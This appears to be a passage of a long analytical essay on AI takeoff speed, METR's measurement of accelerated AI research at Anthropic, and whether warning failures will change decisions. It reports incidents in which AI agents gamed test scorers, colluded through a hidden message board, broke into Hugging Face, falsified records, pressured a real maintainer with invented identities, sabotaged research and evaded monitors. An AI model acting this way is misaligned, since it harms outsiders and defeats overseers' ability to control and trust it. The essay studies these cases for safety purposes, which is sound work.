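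In the discussion after the 2021 debate, when Christiano still put the chance of failing the test at about 30 percent, he gave 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme takeoff that Yudkowsky expects. His reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, which appears to date from early 2023, raised the first figure to 40–50 percent and lowered the second to under 10 percent. (The reply is recognisably his because its writer recalls giving 30 percent "when I wrote this post".) The second figure refers to scenarios like "teleportation", a comparison he took from Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's.

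The two estimates moved in opposite directions because they cover different events. A takeoff with an extreme jump would fail the doubling test, but so would a quick takeoff without one. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives a probability of at least 30 to 40 percent for the second kind.

Extending the tripling example to other growth rates shows how this can happen. Suppose human output stays at 1, while AI output, *a*, grows by a factor of *g* each year. Total output first doubles within a year when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). Dividing this by *g*⁴ gives AI output four years earlier, from which we can calculate the growth in the last column.

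| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.85 times |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.98 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.50 times |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.12 times |

Tripling passes the test only if ordinary human growth is added, and the two faster rates fail it. AI output grows by a constant factor in every row, so none of these takeoffs has a jump.

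Christiano expected the need for new computers and large experiments to slow a takeoff down. But he also thought AI labour might be concentrated in AI research, in which case progress could accelerate when AI did the work of millions of people, well before it did the work of billions. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if general AI earned tens of trillions of dollars a year before it became transformative, and much less certain if it earned only tens or hundreds of billions.

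The figure under 10 percent is more useful for the priority calculation. It suggests a more than 90 percent chance that a takeoff would have usable intermediate systems. That is slightly too high, because some takeoffs that fail the doubling test without "teleportation" might pass through their intermediate systems in days.

### The record of AI systems through 2026

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, an early AI coding model from OpenAI. Christiano thought it was still almost useless and expected its value to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky expected various jumps in its capability, but they did not settle on a bet. By November 2026, Luuk was describing the rapid deployment of AI agents that use software tools, browse the web and run code without step-by-step instructions. People have had years of increasingly useful systems, none of which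 has overpowered human institutions. This counts against the idea that AI would remain a curiosity until the dangerous system arrived.

It counts less against Yudkowsky's own view, because his threshold could still lie ahead. He said in 2021 that a decade of economically important AI without general intelligence would surprise him only mildly, and he gave much better coding models and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions as possible examples.

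Christiano has tried to estimate how much the record should change people's minds. Suppose believers in a fast takeoff think that AI's yearly revenue before takeoff could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion would then rule out a third of their possibilities and multiply the odds in favour of a slow takeoff by 1.5. Revenue of $100 billion would multiply those odds by three, lowering a 20 percent chance of a fast takeoff to about 8 percent. A critic objected that the fast view makes no prediction about the earnings of systems that fall short of AGI, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. Christiano answered that it must make some prediction, because if such systems transformed the world first, the takeoff would be slow.

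Model releases are hard to interpret as evidence about jumps because companies choose when to release. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of each public step depending on arbitrary decisions about timing. Yudkowsky pointed to the many abilities that GPT-2 had lacked and that seemed to appear together in its successor, OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Both can be right, since overall performance can improve smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly.

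The speed of recent progress also weakens part of Christiano's case, because the sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time there is for competition to make progress gradual. He expected trillions of dollars of investment to use up the easy gains before AI became extremely powerful. In the debate he said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, and that a technological upheaval as early as 2025 would have violated important assumptions behind his forecast.

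Christiano's estimates, an imperfect historical count and several years of useful AI make a 10 to 20 percent chance of a jump defensible, provided that a takeoff happens at all. This is a judgement, and someone persuaded by Yudkowsky's threshold argument would estimate a much higher chance. The remaining 80 to 90 percent includes takeoffs that last only a few months.

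## Estimating how long the gradual period will last

An 80 to 90 percent chance of a takeoff without a jump includes takeoffs that last anywhere from a few months to several decades. The expected length depends mainly on how the pace of AI research changes as AI systems take over more of it.

### When AI research speeds itself up

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a takeoff researcher at Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

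A simple model shows how the steps combine. Suppose that each doubling of capability multiplies research labour by 2ᵃ, and that each doubling of labour multiplies total effort by 2ᵇ. Suppose also that each doubling of capability makes the next one 2ᵈ times as much work, because researchers find the easy improvements first. With computing power held fixed, progress accelerates if

ab > d.

AI has to add research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. In the standard model, dA/dt = kAʳ, the exponent r is 1 + ab − d, so this condition is the same as r > 1.

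Small differences in these numbers greatly change how long capability takes to grow, even when it never jumps. Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is 0.5, and the first doubling of capability takes a year. If *d* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the one before, and six doublings take three years. If *d* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 40 percent longer than the one before, and six take almost 17 years.

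The value of *b* depends on how much researchers can achieve without running more experiments. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, *b* is 0.5, so ten times the labour yields only about three times the effort. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a stricter limit, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. They derive from their model that the length of the tasks AI can complete must grow in proportion to computing power, so a shortage of chips would slow AI progress by the same proportion. Davidson raises the possibility that some better algorithms emerge only when developers train at larger scales, which extra labour could not replace.

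Davidson's influential 2023 model includes a similar loop. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, it predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with far superhuman AI within another year. That would be a long gradual takeoff. Forecasters in 2025 also doubted that the loop would become strong soon. In the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave 8 percent.

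### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop is at a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR's researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies. METR does accept free use of their models.

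METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

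METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. They guess that AI causes most of the current extra speed, perhaps 80 percent of it, although other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

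Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubling is also less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Most of the tests have clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result may not carry over to messier work.

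Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's doubling comes on top of that earlier speed-up, which was nearly the same size. But AI was doing little research in early 2024, so a new training method can evidently produce a speed-up of this size without a feedback loop.

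People outside the company would have had trouble seeing the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the scores of unreleased models shows a steeper trend.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed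 little catastrophic risk but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

### From a doubling to a forecast

The AI Futures Project uses METR's numbers to estimate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2⁰·⁸ is about 1.74. Crediting it with 80 percent of the extra progress on a linear scale would give 1.8.

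The figure surprised the forecasters. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had barely changed. Even their most aggressive model run gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who models AI's effect on research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

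For AI to speed up overall progress this much, it must speed up researchers' work far more. Cotra works through the case where overall progress doubles. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If both had contributed equally in the past and only the algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of two to three. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase in labour might be about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working about 12 times as fast with the company's latest internal models.

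Lifland and colleagues then use several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. One method projects AI's "research taste", meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
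| Extend the rising automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last estimate becomes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Several of the simpler methods ignore any further acceleration as AI takes over more research, which makes their estimates conservative, but staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The methods' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they depend heavily on recent data from one company.

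All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The two milestones are therefore only months apart in a large share of the futures they consider likely. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

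These forecasts changed substantially within nine months, which is a reason to treat any estimate of duration as tentative. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the scenario's one-year takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

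### What Christiano's 2026 probabilities refer to

In November 2026, Christiano gave two estimates in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). They are easy to confuse.

He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, summarizes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. The estimate covers only whether such a system will exist, not whether it would try to overthrow anyone.

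Christiano estimated that an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This estimate doesn't assume that developers will go at full speed. He thought the risk would be well above 10 percent if they did and took no precautions that slowed them significantly. The 10 percent and one-third estimates rest on different assumptions about what developers do, so dividing the first by the second doesn't show that he gives superintelligence a 30 percent chance of taking over.

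Neither estimate implies a jump. Christiano describes an intelligence explosion as a process during which people at some point lose the ability to control the systems they are producing, and such a process could include a series of intermediate systems. He now calls for a pause because he has revised his view of how soon and how quickly the process might run.

If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, the takeoff would probably fail his doubling test, because world output would have had little time to accelerate first. That would be consistent with his earlier view, since by 2023 he already thought a takeoff was almost as likely to fail the test as to pass it, and that an extreme jump was unlikely. His forecast of gradual progress still stands, but it is no longer a good reason to count on having several years to react.

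### Reasons to expect a longer climb

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's conclusions, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that AI caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than he had thought. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more compute for experiments. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that experimental compute growing at twice its trend level would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

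Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up researchers as much as they report. If it made each of them seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. Still, there is good reason to distrust self-reports. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much more productive AI made them.

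Together, Tadepalli's figures could explain a modest acceleration. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives 1.38, almost exactly the speed-up that METR found when it included every developer's models. The figures can't explain a doubling, which would need a further factor of about 1.45. The explanation also needs evidence that Anthropic's experimental compute grew that quickly.

Other sceptics question whether the loop can sustain itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. Part of his case was that he saw no runaway acceleration, but he wrote in September, about six weeks before METR published. METR's result weakens that part of his case but does not refute the rest. Even if *ab* is less than *d*, adding AI labour to a human research team can speed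 up progress for a while, before the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down again.

Davidson is less sceptical than Naam but less confident than the AI Futures Project. METR's findings make him think that rising capability produces much more research labour than he had believed, but he learns little from them about how far labour can replace experiments. A doubling is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not keep accelerating progress, but that full automation of AI research would make progress much faster in either case.

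The evidence from Anthropic also covers only AI research. Tadepalli points out that a Superhuman AI Researcher might still need data from many other fields before it could build AI that outperformed experts in all of them. If people could gather that data only slowly, the last part of the takeoff might be the longest. He considers this plausible but hasn't settled on a view.

The slow-takeoff view that Cotra described extends this limit to the physical world, because the loop has to wait for chip factories and robots. Cotra still takes rapid software progress seriously, and calls METR's findings the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Slow factories might delay the later stages of the loop, but would offer less protection from a system that could seize control using existing computers and institutions.

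The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That date implies a long takeoff only if today's systems count as its beginning, since a takeoff that starts later could still be quick. Yet Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years after the debate was published.

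The estimate depends heavily on whether other developers see the same acceleration as Anthropic. Tadepalli takes the recent success of Google DeepMind's models as evidence against the acceleration, because the company caught up without any sign that AI was speeding up its research as much as Anthropic's. But rivals may still be behind Anthropic on unreleased models.

If a gradual takeoff happens and nobody deliberately slows it, a reasonable estimate is about a 50 percent chance that it will be short, 25 percent that it will last several years or more, and 25 percent that its length will fall in between. METR's findings and forecasts based on them suggest a short period, but limits on experiments, data and physical production could make it longer. These probabilities are a judgement, and similar measurements from two or three other companies could change them substantially.

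### How many models and laws fit into a takeoff

The length of the gradual period determines how many times people can learn something and act on it. Todd finds gaps of two to three months between Anthropic's recent model releases. Suppose this pace continues, a careful research project takes six months, and a legislature holds one session a year, as the United States Congress does.

| Length of takeoff | New models | Six-month research projects, one after another | Complete legislative sessions |
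|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2–3 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 months | 6–9 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 60 months | 20–30 | 10 | 4 or 5 |

The number of legislative sessions that fit within a takeoff depends on when it starts. An 18-month takeoff that began in March would end in September of the following year, before the legislature had finished the first session that opened after the takeoff began. Developers would have released six to nine models by then. Some releases are minor updates, so if only one in three were a substantial advance, there would be two or three generations to learn from.

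Having many models does not guarantee time to understand them. In a six-month takeoff, by the time a research team finished studying the first new model, the second or third would already be out, and the team's results might no longer apply. In a five-year takeoff, the team could repeat the study on later models, and lawmakers could pass a rule, see how companies responded and amend it. A new law can affect a six-month takeoff only if it is already in force when the takeoff begins, or if it lets an official act without another vote.

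## Testing whether warning signs appear and change decisions

The models released during a gradual takeoff would give people some failures to learn from. A failure works as a warning only if the danger appears in a system too weak to cause irreversible harm, somebody notices it, people understand what it means, and those who control AI development change course before more dangerous systems arrive.

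The chance that all this happens is the product of four probabilities. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 41 percent of the time. Extra effort does more at a weak step than at a strong one. If the chances are 90 percent for appearance, 80 for detection, 50 for understanding and 40 for response, the total is 14.4 percent. Adding ten points to response would raise the total to 18 percent, while adding ten to appearance would raise it only to 16.

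### What people can learn before the first critical try

The *first critical try* is the first time people run AI that could take over, in circumstances where failure would be permanent. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work then, but complains in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky often moves from this claim to a different one, that nobody can learn anything from earlier failures. A spacecraft's first crewed flight has to bring the crew back alive, but engineers can test the engines and fly empty capsules first. Those tests are useful unless the crewed flight differs from them in a way that matters.

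Christiano points out that researchers can already experiment on small-scale models of alignment failures, and that they have standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they cannot yet meet. He thinks the fact that nothing forces companies to solve alignment makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less.

In December 2022, Christiano discussed what this learning might look like with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. He proposed experiments with a deliberately weak overseer, which corrects an AI when it cheats at a task but which a more capable version of the AI can disable. If the AI behaves well until it is capable enough and then disables the overseer without any failed attempts, the experiment has shown a motive for a takeover. Separate tests would show whether real systems had the means. Christiano thought the two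 kinds of evidence together would be enough to persuade the leading companies. He thought they were carrying on because existing systems posed very little risk, and in 2022 they were right about that.

He also made several forecasts:

- Companies would put 5 to 50 percent of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked.
- If the risks looked significant but subtle, concern about them would delay AI development by three to six months.
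- In his median bad case, the delay would be one to two years. Anything longer would be hard for political and institutional reasons.
- If *deceptive alignment* became a problem, meaning that a model behaved well in training only to pursue other aims later, there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it in advance.

Christiano told Alfour that failed takeover attempts were not that likely, though people sometimes credit him with predicting them. He said he did expect failures prominent enough to be a relevant comparison.

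Alfour found the estimates of delay plausible but expected companies to invest only 1 to 5 percent, much of it in work that wouldn't help. He thought companies would dismiss laboratory demonstrations as artificial, and that a real system would not attempt a coup until it was likely to succeed. He worried most that a model able to take notes and use tools would become part of a larger system, whose aims nobody could find by examining the model alone. Christiano accepted that this was possible in principle.

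### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

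METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

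The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had impossible tasks and had quickly found a way to work out the expected answers without solving them. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for data that would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

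Staff at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the following sequence.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
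| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert showed that agents had taken administrator control of the software store | Took the store offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, although agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
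| 19–20 July | A third alert led to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

Somebody saw the danger more than six weeks before the break-in, but the main failure was in understanding it. OpenAI's responders treated the July alert as a security fault, so they repaired the damage and restarted the tests without addressing the agents' tendency to look for ways out. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection.

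In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That test favours the current version, because the company had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while studying the incident.

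The sequence suggests that another team discovering the same behaviour in June would have achieved little, whereas a rule about whom to tell and who could stop a run might have prevented the break-in with almost no effort. OpenAI has since introduced such a rule, under which responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

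Almost everything known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR's investigators spent six days at the company, studied mainly the week of 7 to 13 July, and could not query the model responsible for most of the activity. Their agreed scope excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. Commenters on the forum version of the report objected that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent. The findings are still far more informative than a company's account alone, but they don't show how often similar warnings go unheeded.

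### What the break-in changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run on hold, and the hold was still in place on 26 August. It also began to require monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests that give them tools. In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, so the break-in does not explain all of these decisions.

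The effect spread beyond one company. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. But Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

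METR had already documented dozens of incidents of similar behaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers were worried because the problem had apparently gone on longer and spread further than they first thought. OpenAI changed its training plans only after a break-in at another company had become public. If that pattern is typical, warnings that stay inside a company or harm nobody will often have much less effect on decisions.

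### The British test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge. In 10 of these attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

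AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff quickly understood how serious it was, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. They had an advantage over OpenAI's responders in June because they soon found that the agent had targeted outsiders, while the activity at OpenAI had looked like an internal matter.

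But the agents' actions began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own incident. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access without monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider this choice as models improved. Four days is very little time to change a testing programme. Still, a widely reported example did not immediately change how AISI worked, and other organisations are unlikely to be faster, since AISI exists to spot such dangers.

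Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. The difference is still large enough to suggest that developers' choices affect this behaviour.

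According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the website was probably real but apparently concluded that the developers on it were part of the test. That mistake would be a reassuring explanation for its behaviour, but when AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

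Anthropic found a different fault in its own evaluations. In four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched its past evaluations, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. Developers can therefore look for missed warnings long after the event if they keep the records and have a model they trust to read them.

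### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

Christiano was right that people could study dangerous behaviour in weaker systems. In November 2025, AISI looked for signs that three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research and found none. In later tests, AISI placed models partway through an act of sabotage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent and Opus 4.6 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. These experiments did not prepare AISI for the different form of misconduct it saw in July, when the agents' behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated.

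The break-in also fits his expectation of prominent failures short of a takeover attempt. It happened in the real world, to an unwilling victim, before AI could overpower human institutions. Alfour's prediction that a system would not attempt a coup until it could win remains untested, because these agents were pursuing a test score and had no apparent plan to seize power.

His worry about larger systems looks stronger than it did in 2022. OpenAI gave each agent a separate task, but the message board let them divide up work and pursue aims that none of them had started with. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. An investigator who examined only the underlying model would have missed much of this. But each agent wrote down what it was doing, so people could reconstruct the collective behaviour from the agents' reasoning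 and messages.

The forecast about investment is harder to score. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (running of models) that it monitors. That is not 20 percent of the company's investment, and monitoring is only one part of alignment. Christiano anticipated this difficulty when he predicted that Alfour would look at companies' spending and decide that much of it was not real alignment work.

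So far, the delay has been much shorter than Christiano estimated. He expected subtle risks to cause a delay of three to six months, but the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some training at one company. Two weeks is less than a quarter of the usual gap between Anthropic's recent releases. The hold on OpenAI's largest run lasted longer, but METR estimated in October that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. Christiano could still prove right if stronger evidence appears, because he expected the longest delays once tests suggested that an AI coup might succeed. For now, it would be unwise to count on a warning slowing the whole field by several months.

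### Why later failures may give less warning

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar to one another, because training is so expensive that most systems in use will be copies or close relatives of a few models. If one copy is dangerously misaligned, the others probably are too, so when the first serious failure occurs, the remaining systems might not be trustworthy either. AI capabilities could therefore grow gradually without a small failure occurring before a large one.

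The Hugging Face incident partly supports this argument. METR looked at 533 agents that were already active on the message board when the attack began, and over 90 percent quickly joined in. Similarity also complicated the investigation. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and one of the analysing agents played down a plainly deceptive act. But the British results show that models from different developers, and different models from one developer, can behave very differently under the same conditions. The objection is therefore strongest when a company uses copies of a single model throughout its operations, including to check its own work.

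These agents were similar enough to later, more capable ones to reveal a fault in how OpenAI trained them. Near-identical systems might fail together without warning, but an earlier, weaker generation with the same fault can still provide a warning, unless the fault stays hidden until a system is strong enough to exploit it.

Capable systems may also hide problems deliberately. AISI acknowledged in its 2025 study that its method could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success. Christiano argues that training should weed out systems that conceal their abilities, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things. That makes hidden capability less likely, but a system that shows all its abilities can still conceal its intentions.

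The July incidents include early forms of concealment. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Whenever METR saw agents explain their tampering, their stated goal was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The agent in the British incident went further, editing its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code.

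Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, thinks OpenAI's agents could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on deceiving humans. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she describes the incident as more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, and she is not sure that another warning this clear will come in time. Her estimate of the distance is an impression, since nobody can measure it. Her concern is still well founded because the same skills that made this incident visible on such a large scale could make a later one harder to find.

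Hubinger raised a different difficulty in 2025. He thought current models were fairly well aligned but did not yet pose the hardest problem, which is overseeing systems whose work people cannot judge. METR's investigators could tell that breaking into another company was wrong once they read what the agents had written, but they might not be able to tell whether a superhuman researcher's design for its successor was honest. Lessons from July about alerts and access should carry over to such systems, but methods that depend on people recognising bad behaviour may stop working. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, similarly expects disaster mainly where trial and error fails.

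Scale is already a problem, even when the behaviour is easy to judge. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days to study roughly 1,300 transcripts and the message board, and had to delegate much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. A commenter on the forum version of its report warned that cooperation among many agents may not be visible in any single transcript.

OpenAI's main remedy depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. Seetharaman reports that OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about how well this works, and some early research shows that a model may leave plans to break rules out of its written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, uses interviews with 25 experts to assess how the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI might change. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported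 that this ability is already weakening. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Recent models instructed to escape from weak simulated test environments also evaded a monitor more often if it could see only their actions.

AISI found that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning, so alternatives need to be developed while models still write down most of their plans. During that time, researchers can check a new detection method's results against what the models wrote. Once the written reasoning becomes unreliable, it will be much harder to tell whether a method that raises no alarm is working.

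## Testing whether AI systems can speed up safety research

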